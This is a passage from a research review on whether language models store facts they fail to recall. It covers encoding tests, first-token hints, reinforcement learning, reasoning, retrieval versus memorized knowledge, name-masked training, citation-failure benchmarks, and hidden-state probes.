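A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. This would produce a gap even if all six tasks were equally hard. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1-(1-0.9)^2 = 0.99 \qquad\qquad P(\text{known}) = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

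which is close to the results for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro without thinking. The gap for rare facts could come about in the same way. Pass rates of 96% on popular facts and 89% on rare ones would mean that the model knows 85% and 63% of them, while it would encode about 99% or more of both. Real results are not independent, since a model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, and this makes the gap smaller than in the example.

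The arithmetic does not refute the argument, because a model that answers correctly in one setting and wrongly in another has probably stored the fact and failed to recall it. But the measured gap between stored and recalled facts depends on how many questions the researchers ask. GPT-5 failed at least one direct question for 17% of the facts it encoded, and adding the two reverse questions raised this to about 35%. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone who only wants to ask a direct question, such as where Oasis first played.

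Calderon and colleagues chose the contrast deliberately, arguing that a single correct reproduction is enough to show storage, whereas knowledge should not depend on how someone asks. When they repeated the analysis with other thresholds, up to 0.99, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, and recall failures made up a larger share of the errors. This answers the concern that 0.5 is too lenient. It doesn't solve the other problem, because a new threshold applies to both definitions, and the rule is still "either of two" for storage and "all of four" for knowledge.

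The source passage may also help a model guess the answer. If a text is about a Manchester band in the early 1990s, only a few clubs are likely. The filters removed facts that Gemini judged easy to guess, and the smallest Gemma model encoded only 14% of the rest, so the passages don't let every fluent model guess the answers. But a much larger model is better at guessing. The researchers could measure the effect of guessing directly by testing a model on passages about events after its training data end, since it cannot have stored those facts.

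Several other checks supported the results. Grades from GPT-5 matched those from the first grader for 98.2% of 4,160 answers. Reverse questions were still harder when the researchers included facts that the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places. In 104 comparisons between the two wordings of a question, they found no significant difference. An overall success rate can stay the same even if a model recalls some facts only with one wording and others only with the other, so this result does not necessarily contradict the older evidence that wording matters.

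### Facts that a model has only partly learned

Models may learn facts gradually, whereas the distinction between missing and unrecalled facts assumes that a fact is either stored or not. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. At intervals, they asked each model to name the cure and to judge whether a proposed cure was correct. The models learned to judge correctly before they could produce the answer. With too little training, they recognized facts well above chance but produced almost none, even though they were instructed to reason first.

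On this account, a model that recognizes a fact but cannot produce it may only need more training on that fact. The remedy would be more training text, which Calderon and colleagues recommend for encoding failures. The objection applies mainly to their multiple-choice results, because their encoding tasks require the model to write the answer itself, which is harder than recognizing it.

A second experiment by Davidson and colleagues supports the idea that models can retain facts they fail to recall. When they then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the earlier facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and then leveled off. Large models may therefore fail to recall some facts that they could once produce.

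*LUMOS* (2026), which compares models' answers with their training text, provides similar evidence from ordinary facts. When an entity appeared only once in the text, models chose the right answer from four options 54 to 68% of the time, depending on model size, but could not reliably produce the facts themselves. A model can therefore store some information from a single mention that it often cannot recall.

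A model may also store facts separately for different kinds of question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) followed 230 facts through the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B, using six formats that included sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If every format drew on one store, a fact the model could produce in one format should appear in the others as soon as the model could handle those formats, but in 47.9% of testable cases it did not.

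They also looked for the parameters behind each fact in other open models. In a test on countries and their official languages, switching off a small group of parameters cut accuracy on one fact in one format by 29 to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. So a model that completes a Wikipedia passage correctly may still fail a question about the same fact, because answering it may use partly different parameters that haven't learned the fact. Testing in more formats makes the result depend less on any one of them.

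### Why specialist scores are so much lower

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts in WikiProfile but answered 39% of the specialist questions in AA-Omniscience correctly. Most of the difference probably comes from the choice of facts. WikiProfile uses the opening text of Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to include in training data, and its creators looked for facts that even small models might encode. Artificial Analysis chose the AA-Omniscience questions to be difficult for leading models.

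With thinking enabled, Gemini-2.5-Flash met the strict four-question rule for knowledge on about 65% of the facts in WikiProfile. It answered 28% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly, even though that benchmark asks only one question per fact.

AA-Omniscience also has no encoding tasks, so nobody can tell from its scores how many of the missed facts a model has stored. Some of GPT-5's errors on it may be recall failures too. But a 95% encoding rate on Wikipedia facts is no reason to expect a similar rate for contract law or industrial chemistry, and Calderon and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other material.

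*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), by contrast, tests models on facts that appear in only a handful of web documents. Its test, ElephantBench, takes these facts from pages that the usual quality filters would remove before training. Encoding tasks on facts like these would show much better whether a model has stored the facts it is asked about.

### Supplying the first piece of the answer

If a model has stored an answer but cannot recall it, a small hint should often be enough to bring it out. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this with First-Token Cueing. They placed the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model finish it. They left out one-token answers, because the hint would have been the whole answer.

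The experiment covered 16 open models, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion parameters, and three sets of English questions. The hint corrected 40 to 50% of the errors in 13 of the models and a smaller share, down to about a fifth, in the three weakest. A random first token made every model less accurate. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible but wrong first token also lowered accuracy, but a neutral opening phrase made no difference.

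Sok and colleagues point out that the hint also carries information. A model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris without knowing the fact. Results in other languages suggest that this information contributes to the gains. Russian had one of the smallest gains, probably because the first token in Russian is often a single letter, which narrows the options less.

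To separate stored facts from good guesses, the researchers paired questions with the same type of answer. They gave the model each question with the start of its correct answer and, in a separate run, with the start of its partner's answer, which was wrong for that question. For a question about the Olympics, the model might get the correct start, "P", in one run and "L", for London, in the other. The researchers used questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely choices, and matched the two starts by the probability the model assigned them.

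The four models in this experiment changed their original answers about as often after a correct start as after a wrong one. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, changed its answer 74% of the time after the correct start and 78% after the wrong one. But the models continued the correct start more confidently than the wrong one in 60 to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. This is good evidence of some stored knowledge, but the rate is low enough that many of the corrected answers could still be guesses.

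In another comparison, Llama 3.1 8B answered each question 16 times with thinking and without a hint. It gave at least one right answer for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. Sok and colleagues treat even one right answer as a sign that the model has stored the fact. This standard is looser than the one in WikiProfile's encoding tasks, which exclude thinking and require the right answer more than half the time.

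### Rewarding rare correct answers

Models can also learn to recall better. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded only correct answers to factual questions, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not learn the tested facts from the training.

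Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms, averaged over three models with seven or eight billion parameters each. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Ordinary training on the correct answers gave 29.5%, so learning what a good answer looks like can't fully explain the gain.

To see where the gains came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, then checked which wrong answers the training had corrected. When the correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, the trained model gave it about 52% of the time. When it had appeared in at least 65, the figure was about 84%. When it had never appeared, the trained models still got 6 to 13% of the questions right.

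Those last cases suggest that the model had stored some facts it couldn't recall in 128 attempts, although a few may be lucky guesses. Sampling more answers supports the general explanation. After training, a model did as well with one or two attempts as it had done before with 16 to 32. With 256 attempts, the models got nearly the same facts right before and after training. Training had mostly made them more likely to give correct answers that they had previously given only rarely.

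Training only on questions whose correct answers had not appeared in 128 samples gave about 83% of the full gain, though these questions made up about 18% of the training data. Further sampling during training produced a few correct answers, and the rewards made them more common.

The method did not work on SimpleQA, where the models answered only about 4 to 5% of questions correctly both before and after training. The experiment does not show whether the models lacked the facts or produced correct answers too rarely for the training to reward them.

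### How thinking helps a model recall a single fact

It is easy to see why thinking helps with a calculation, but less clear why it should help a model recall the name of a club. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models with thinking switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this figure for all three models on both question sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, so breaking a problem into steps was probably not the main cause of the improvement.

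Part of the benefit of thinking comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler. A single copy of the sentence helped less. Very long filler did not help further and eventually lowered accuracy, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

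The other part comes from related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without thinking. With thinking, it listed the earlier kings and reached the right one, Birendra. The example is imperfect because counting through a list is partly a way of working out the answer. The researchers extracted the facts from thinking texts like this one, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of the same length. On the simpler question set, which asks for one direct fact at a time, the researchers left thinking on and replaced the model's usual thinking text with the extracted facts. The model then did as well as with full thinking.

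Thinking may also help partly because it gives the model access to a fact through another question format. When Elhelo and colleagues switched off the parameters that a model used for a fact in one format, thinking restored much of the lost accuracy. When they switched off the parameters for the other formats, accuracy fell more for answers with thinking than for direct answers.

Recalling related facts can also mislead the model. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts in each thinking text. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the checked facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking text and the final answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

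### Testing whether a model lacks a fact

A developer may want to show that a model lacks certain knowledge, for instance after removing dangerous material from the training text. Failure on a closed-book question is weak evidence of this, because the same model might give the answer when it continues a passage, reasons first, or is given the answer's first token, or after a little more training.

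Repeated sampling helps only up to a point. If a model gives the correct answer with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it never appears in n attempts is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A model that gives the correct answer 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of missing it in all 128 attempts. If all 128 attempts fail, we can rule out only probabilities above about 2.3%, with 95% confidence. Yang and colleagues likewise conclude from their repaired answers that a fact may still be in the model even if it never appears in a limited sample.

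A stronger test would count a fact as encoded after one success, as WikiProfile does, but would try many more settings: passages, both directions of the question, several formats, thinking and first-token hints. It would also need matching questions about invented facts to measure how often the model guesses correctly. If the model does no better on the real facts than on the invented ones in any of these settings, the real facts are probably missing or very hard to bring out. The stricter rule is more suitable for a developer who wants to know whether users can rely on the model, because a user who asks once doesn't benefit from an answer that the model would have given to another form of the question.

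## The view that stored knowledge matters little because facts can be looked up

Putting a page about the Boardwalk in the prompt helps a model whose parameters lack the fact as well as one that stores the fact but can't easily recall it. People who favor lookup therefore see little point in finding out which problem a model has.

### The case for lookup

An editor can correct a document in minutes, and the next answer based on it will reflect the correction, whereas correcting a model's parameters takes further training. An answer based on a page can also cite it, so a user can check the claim that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk. The parameters don't record where a fact came from. And if a model only has to be good at understanding the text it is given, it can be smaller and cheaper to run.

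Lookup already works well on short questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with thinking and web search scores 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of that test's items are faulty, so there is little left to gain. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, from Hacks/Hackers, reports that Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% from stored knowledge and 73.2% with search in FACTS, Google's set of tests for factual accuracy. The two parts of FACTS use different questions, so the difference only roughly indicates what search adds.

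### A model trained to hold few facts

*Knowledgeless Language Models* takes the argument furthest. It suggests that if a model will get its facts from documents, memorizing them in training may do more harm than good, because the model may rely on its memory instead of the documents.

The researchers used a program to find the names in the training text and replace each with a placeholder made of a type and a number, such as PERSON184. A name keeps its placeholder throughout one document but gets an unrelated one in the next. The model can therefore learn how articles about bands are written, but it can't learn from thousands of articles that Oasis is linked to the Boardwalk. Numbers and dates stay in the text, and the program misses 10 to 13% of the names. When someone uses the model, software masks the names in the question and the documents, then restores the real names in the answer.

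Each masked model had a twin with the same design and amount of training, but the names were left in the twin's training text. The masked models could recall almost nothing, but they were better than their twins at reading a supplied text. The masked model with three billion parameters answered 26.9% of Natural Questions correctly from a supplied text, compared with 22.1% for its twin. It also scored higher on FEVER, which tests whether a model can judge if a text supports a claim (94.9 against 87.5).

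The next experiment was closer to real use, because a keyword search of Wikipedia supplied the passages and some of them were unhelpful. These are the results for models with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Score, ordinary model | Score, masked model | Abstained, ordinary | Abstained, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 | 11% | 19% |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 | 10% | 17% |
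| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 | 13% | 20% |

The masked model abstained more often and still scored higher. The reported relative gain is 20 to 25% on all three tests, but the gain calculated from the FEVER figures is only 6%.

It is less certain that the gains come from holding fewer facts. A placeholder also shows what type of thing a name refers to, so in a masked passage, a question that begins with "who" has only a few candidate answers, all marked PERSON. The researchers compared masking with other ways of disturbing the training text, such as hiding random words or shuffling the names. These helped only slightly, but none of them labels the names by type.

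Scale is another limitation. The largest training set had 20 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what goes into a leading model, and the researchers trained every model further on each test's own practice questions. The advantage did not shrink as the training set grew to that size, which is encouraging but doesn't show how a full-size masked model would perform.

### Where stored knowledge enters a lookup

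A model that answers the Boardwalk question by lookup uses stored knowledge throughout. It has to notice that it should search, write a query, find the right page, read it, and decide what to do if the page contradicts its memory.

A model whose parameters strongly favor "The Stone Roses" may answer without searching. If it does search, its query depends on what it has already learned. Many towns have had a Boardwalk of some kind, so a model that has learned that this one was a club in Manchester can write a much better query than one that has only the words of the question.

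The search engine does most of the searching, but the model usually chooses which pages to open, and it needs some idea of which sites are reliable. Some search engines are built from language models, and storing fewer facts may even help these engines. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, an engine built from a masked model found a suitable passage for 75.4% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset, compared with 70.6% for one built from an ordinary model.

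Reading also takes background knowledge. An article might say only that Liam Gallagher's band made its debut at the club, which answers the question for a reader who knows which band that was. A model without this knowledge has to recognize that it needs a second page to identify the band.

### Whether models can tell when to search

Suppose a model searches on a share s of the questions. It gets a share r of these right, and a share m of the questions that it answers without searching. Its overall accuracy is

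$$A = s\,r + (1-s)\,m$$

If s is 0.6, r is 0.9 and m is 0.3, the accuracy is 66%. A perfect search engine and perfect reading would raise it only to 72%, because the model answers 40% of the questions without searching.

In one experiment, the masked models could choose whether to search Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, the masked model searched 56% of the time and its twin 41%. The masked model's share of unsupported answers was 13.2%, compared with 21.5% for its twin. That is an improvement, but a model that can recall almost nothing should search nearly every time, so having few facts does not by itself make a model recognize that it lacks them.

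The TriviaQA result from the same experiment is hard to explain. The masked model searched on 49% of the questions and scored 61.7. Even if every search led to a correct answer, the formula implies that the model also answered about a quarter of the remaining questions correctly from memory, but models of this kind scored 1 to 2% on closed-book tests. The score may leave out questions the model declined to answer, in which case it overstates how well the model would serve someone who needs an answer every time.

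Fan and colleagues found that models are worst at recognizing gaps in their knowledge of subjects they know a little about. They asked models short questions about invented paintings and papers, and about real but obscure things, such as paintings by lesser-known artists in local galleries and research papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models often declined to answer questions about the invented items but tended to guess about the real ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure item leaves some trace in the parameters, enough to prompt a guess. This is a serious problem for lookup, because models most need to search when the facts are obscure.

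The information needed to decide whether to look something up may be present inside the model even when its answers do not reflect it. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four open models. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's hidden states (its internal activity as it processes a text). From the hidden states just before the first word of the answer, the probes predicted, among other things, whether a request needed outside information. For example, "What is Cristiano Ronaldo's current club?" needs outside information, while "Which chemical element has the symbol Fe?" does not.

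The probe for Llama 3.1 8B got this distinction right on 97% of 920 test requests. On 220 requests with misleading wording, such as a question that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but includes the number it asks for, probes were about 20 to 24 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the text. When the researchers asked the same models to classify the requests in words, with four examples, the models did substantially worse than the probes.

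However, the labels depend on the type of question, not on what the particular model knows. For example, all SimpleQA questions count as answerable from memory, but in experiments by Yang and colleagues, models including Llama 3.1 8B got only about 4 to 5% of them right. A probe that marks such a question as needing no search gets full credit, although the model would almost certainly answer it wrongly. The probes are good at recognizing requests for live or changing information. To test whether they also recognize gaps in a model's knowledge, researchers would have to label each question by whether that model can answer it.

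A developer can avoid the problem by making the system search on every question. That takes more time and money, but it sets s to 1, so the result depends entirely on how well the model finds and reads the pages.

### Search in long answers

In a long answer, even a model that always searches may make many statements it never checks. HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, tests this with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim.

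For the first three subjects, an automated judge picks out up to five claims per answer, searches for the cited source and opens its full text, including PDF files. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support what the model attributes to it. One model cited a real paper on SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, when according to the paper the answers should not change over time. In programming, where citations are rare, the whole answer fails if it includes even one package or function that doesn't exist.

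The paper is from February 2026, and its newest models are from late 2025. It reports results with web search for two of them. The table gives the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of answers that failed.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
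| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| The same with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped a great deal overall, but even with it, almost a third of Opus 4.5's claims and answers failed. Newer models probably do better, since the average failure rate without search fell from 64.8% for GPT-5 with thinking, released in August 2025, to 53.8% for GPT-5.2, released four months later.

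The failure rate rose with search for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and Opus 4.5 on programming. Fan and colleagues do not explain either increase, and both are small enough to be chance. The legal rate rose by 2.1 points on about 1,500 claims, where chance alone could produce a difference of about 3.4 points. The programming rate rose by 3.3 points on 600 answers, where chance alone could produce a difference of about 5. In a separate check, the failure rate of another model, GLM-4.7, on legal questions ranged from 64.6 to 69.4% when the researchers changed only how randomly it chose its words.

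The programming result, if real, mostly concerns one language. Opus 4.5 had about 20 more failed answers with search than without, and about 13 of them were in Elixir, a less common language. The pages it found may have described other versions of a package, or searching may have led it to write longer programs, with more room for error. It seems less likely that search is harmful in programming generally, since it halved GPT-5.2's failure rate in programming, including in Elixir.

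On research questions, search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with an invented or incorrect source from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 28.1% to 6.4%. But even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's. One reason is that the models could not open PDF files from the search results, so they may have seen only a summary of a paper and filled in the details from memory. Opus 4.5 cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, so the difference between the two models may partly reflect which sources they chose rather than how carefully they read.

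Errors can also carry over into later answers. Between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer to a research question reappeared later in the conversation. A model that relies on its previous answer may not search for that fact again.

The failure rates don't measure how many false statements the models make, because the judge also fails a true claim if the cited page supports only part of it. When two graduate students labeled about 120 claims, the judge agreed with them on 87.9% of the verdicts about content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. The scores without search are even less suitable for measuring stored knowledge, because a model has to know both a fact and an exact source for it.

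The benchmark's own judge checks each claim with up to five rounds of search, which weakens the objection that nobody can look up every statement. The searches for ten answers cost about 11 cents, plus the cost of the model that reads the results. A developer could run a similar check on an answer before showing it to the user. The obstacles are delay and the judge's mistakes, which matter more in a live conversation than in a report that someone will read the next day.

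### When memory and the page disagree

If a model has stored that the band Oasis no longer exists and a search returns a review of a reunion concert, the model has to resolve the conflict between the stored fact and the review. This is harder if the search also returns older pages that match the stored fact.

*We Called a Real Release a Hallucination* (Churchill, 2026) describes an AI news filter at the company Workloft that picked out an Anthropic announcement about a standard for AI agents that operate laboratory equipment. The next check flagged the announcement as probably invented, because the subject was unexpected for Anthropic and a detail about a quantum computer's laser sounded made up. The announcement was real, and opening Anthropic's page was enough to correct the mistake. According to Churchill, a model cannot distinguish an event that happened after its training from an invented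 one. This is only one anecdote, but such failures would be hard to notice, because users don't see the true news that a filter discards.

Masked training is meant to prevent such conflicts by limiting what the model memorizes. In the search experiments, the masked model outscored its ordinary twin by 3.3 points when the search found the right passage and by 8.4 points when it did not. The lead was larger when the search failed, even though memory might be expected to help most then. The ordinary model may have relied on unreliable memories in those cases.

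But stored knowledge can also protect a model from a bad source. If a prank page contains the claim that the Beatles played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a model that has stored when the Beatles were active can reject it, while a model without that knowledge has to accept the page or find another. Researchers could test whether stored facts help or hurt by giving a model pages that contradict its closed-book answers, with the page right in half the cases and the model right in the other half. They would then count how often the model wrongly keeps its own answer and how often it wrongly gives it up.

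### A test for systems that always have search

Closed-book tests remain worthwhile for a system with search if gaps in stored knowledge still lead to wrong answers. A developer could ask each question without search, ask it again with search, and compare how often the second answer is wrong:

$$D = P(\text{wrong with search} \mid \text{wrong without}) - P(\text{wrong with search} \mid \text{right without})$$

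If D is close to zero in every subject, the closed-book result does not help the developer predict how the finished system will perform, and the developer can drop the test.

A large D would be harder to interpret. Facts a model doesn't know often have few good pages about them, so both answers may be wrong because the fact is obscure. A fairer comparison uses the same question and the same search tool for several models, some of which know the fact. Comparing pairs of models trained with and without the documents that contain the fact would be better still.

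The masked models and their twins come closest to such pairs. Their results favor lookup, but they are small models answering mostly short questions. The experiment would have to cover full-sized models and long answers, where HalluHard found most of the remaining errors. It should also include a run where the system searches on every question. If D disappears in that run, the model was failing to recognize when it lacked a fact, and the developer can fix this by making it search more often. If D remains large, missing knowledge is also affecting how the model writes queries or reads pages, and the developer still needs to know which facts it lacks.

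## Whether hidden states reveal facts that answers do not

To find facts that a model stores but fails to recall, evaluators can ask about them in more ways. They can also examine the model's internal activity while it processes a question and a possible answer. If that activity differs reliably between right and wrong answers, the model may store facts that never appear in its output.

### How an internal probe works

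A model represents each token of its input as a list of several thousand numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often 30 to 50. Each layer revises the lists, partly by using information from earlier tokens. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. Only the last step turns a hidden state into probabilities for the next token, and that step may not use all the information in the hidden state.

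To train an internal probe, researchers collect questions with right and wrong answers and label each pair. They run the pairs through the model, save the hidden state at the end of each answer, and fit a linear classifier:

$$p(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry in h, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b so that right answers score high and wrong answers score low, while the model's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new questions, because a classifier with thousands of weights can easily memorize its training examples.

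A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of examples. If most of the right answers come from questions about famous people and most of the wrong ones from questions about obscure people, the probe can do well by detecting whether the person is famous.

### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

The most careful attempt to measure hidden knowledge is by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, an earlier study by the lead author of *Thinking to Recall*. It defines knowledge of a question as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a set A of right answers, a set B of wrong ones and a scoring function S, the measure is

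$$K=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}[S(a)>S(b)]$$

which is the share of right-wrong pairs that S puts in the right order. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

An external scoring function may use only the probabilities the model outputs. The study tested three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to check it. An internal function may also use hidden states, and the study used a probe for this. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if the internal function gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

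Take the Boardwalk question with two right and three wrong answers. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stone Roses | no | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Oasis | yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Happy Mondays | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The Smiths | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| The Gallagher brothers' band | yes | 0.01 | 0.35 |

There are six pairs. The model gives "Oasis" a higher probability than two of the wrong answers and "The Gallagher brothers' band" a higher probability than none, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. The probe ranks five pairs correctly and errs only in scoring "The Stone Roses" above "The Gallagher brothers' band", so K is 5/6, or 0.83. K* is 0 in both cases. If the probe had scored "The Gallagher brothers' band" at 0.45, its K and K* would both be 1.

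### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. These questions are hard to guess and usually have one clear answer. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the one from the answer key if the model had not produced it. A grader model labeled all the answers. Its accuracy was above 99% in a hand check of 1,080 labels, weighted to match the full data.

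They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the model's correct answer and a wrong one sampled from the same model. Since both answers belong to the same question, the probe could not succeed just by recognizing easy questions.

The probe gave a higher K than the best external function for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, but was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method, and it worked especially well for Llama. So some of what the models fail to generate can still be detected without using their hidden states, by anyone who already has the right answer to ask about.

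On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. When the right answer was added, the probe scored it above every wrong one on 9% of all questions, even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter rule that also required the model to assign the right answer a probability below 1%.

One example is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW has an engine with the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses". Ranking answers by probability ordered three of eight pairs correctly, asking the model to check the answers ordered five correctly, and the probe ordered all eight correctly. But the question contains the word "Volvo", so a probe that only favored answers associated with that word would also succeed.

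The 9% is unlikely to be luck. Judging by the study's counts, the models produced more than 200 different answers per question about spouses, so a random ranking would rarely put the right one first. The probe also can't be reproducing the model's output probabilities, because those would rank an answer the model never generated near the bottom.

However, the added correct answer came from a database, while its competitors came from the model and may include garbled or invented names. A probe that detects the names of real people and companies would be more likely to rank the correct answer first, even if the model had not stored the fact. The researchers could check this by adding real but wrong answers that the model also never generated, such as someone else's spouse, and counting how often the probe ranks those first.

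K* is also a weaker standard than "perfect knowledge" suggests. The formal definition covers all plausible answers and all wordings of a question, but the experiment used only the sampled answers and one wording. In the Volvo example, the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first but gave it a score of only 0.47, meaning slightly more likely wrong than right.

The practical gain was small. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the samples included one would have given 44.3%, so the probe picked a wrong answer on almost half of those questions. If the answer key's entry had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have risen to 32.0%. The size of the gap in K predicted these gains poorly. Gemma had by far the larger gap but gained one point, while Llama gained 3.3.

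### Errors that look like recall

A probe can detect many errors without measuring whether an answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the subject. If a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", it is wrong, but it is using a strong and real association between Obama and Chicago. If it says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it is probably guessing from the form of the sentence.

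To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences. They then blocked the connections that carry information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They labeled an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. About 16% of Llama's errors were associated.

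They tested several ways of telling errors from correct answers and scored each by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. These are the results for Llama.

| Method | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
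| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Page views contain no information about the model, yet they identified unassociated errors almost as well as the probes did. Much of a probe's apparent success may therefore come from distinguishing well-known subjects from obscure ones. For the least viewed subjects, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed subjects, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors, which the probes miss, are more common for the subjects users are likely to ask about.

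Training Llama to decline questions gave a similar result. When trained on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but also 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. When trained on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to associated errors.

This result comes partly from the labeling, because the researchers chose associated errors that depend on the subject at least as much as correct answers do. To reduce this concern, they also disturbed the hidden states of the subject and the last token, and associated errors again resembled correct answers. Still, a score of 0.69 is well above chance, so the hidden states contain some information that separates even these errors from correct answers.

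The objection is weaker against *Inside-Out* than against probes that compare answers to different questions. *Inside-Out* compares answers to the same question, so the subject's popularity is the same for every candidate. But the probe could still be ranking candidates by how strongly the model associates them with the subject. A man's wife is usually more closely associated with him than a random woman is, whether or not the model has stored that they are married. The hardest wrong candidates to rule out would be people with other strong ties to him, such as a sister or business partner.

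### What else a probe can learn

If a probe detects something specific to one model's memory, a probe on another model's hidden states should be worse at predicting whether the first model answers correctly. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues tested this in *Masked by Consensus* (2026) with three models of seven to nine billion parameters. Their probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only hidden states computed from the question. For two of the three models, probes on another model's hidden states did about as well on factual questions as probes on the model's own.

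One reason is that models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts Gemma's success also predicts Llama's fairly well. On the questions where two models differed, a model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5% in all nine factual comparisons, and none in mathematics. The advantage grew in later layers, as expected if the model recalls facts gradually. A model's hidden states therefore contain private information about what it can recall, but much less than an ordinary probe score suggests.

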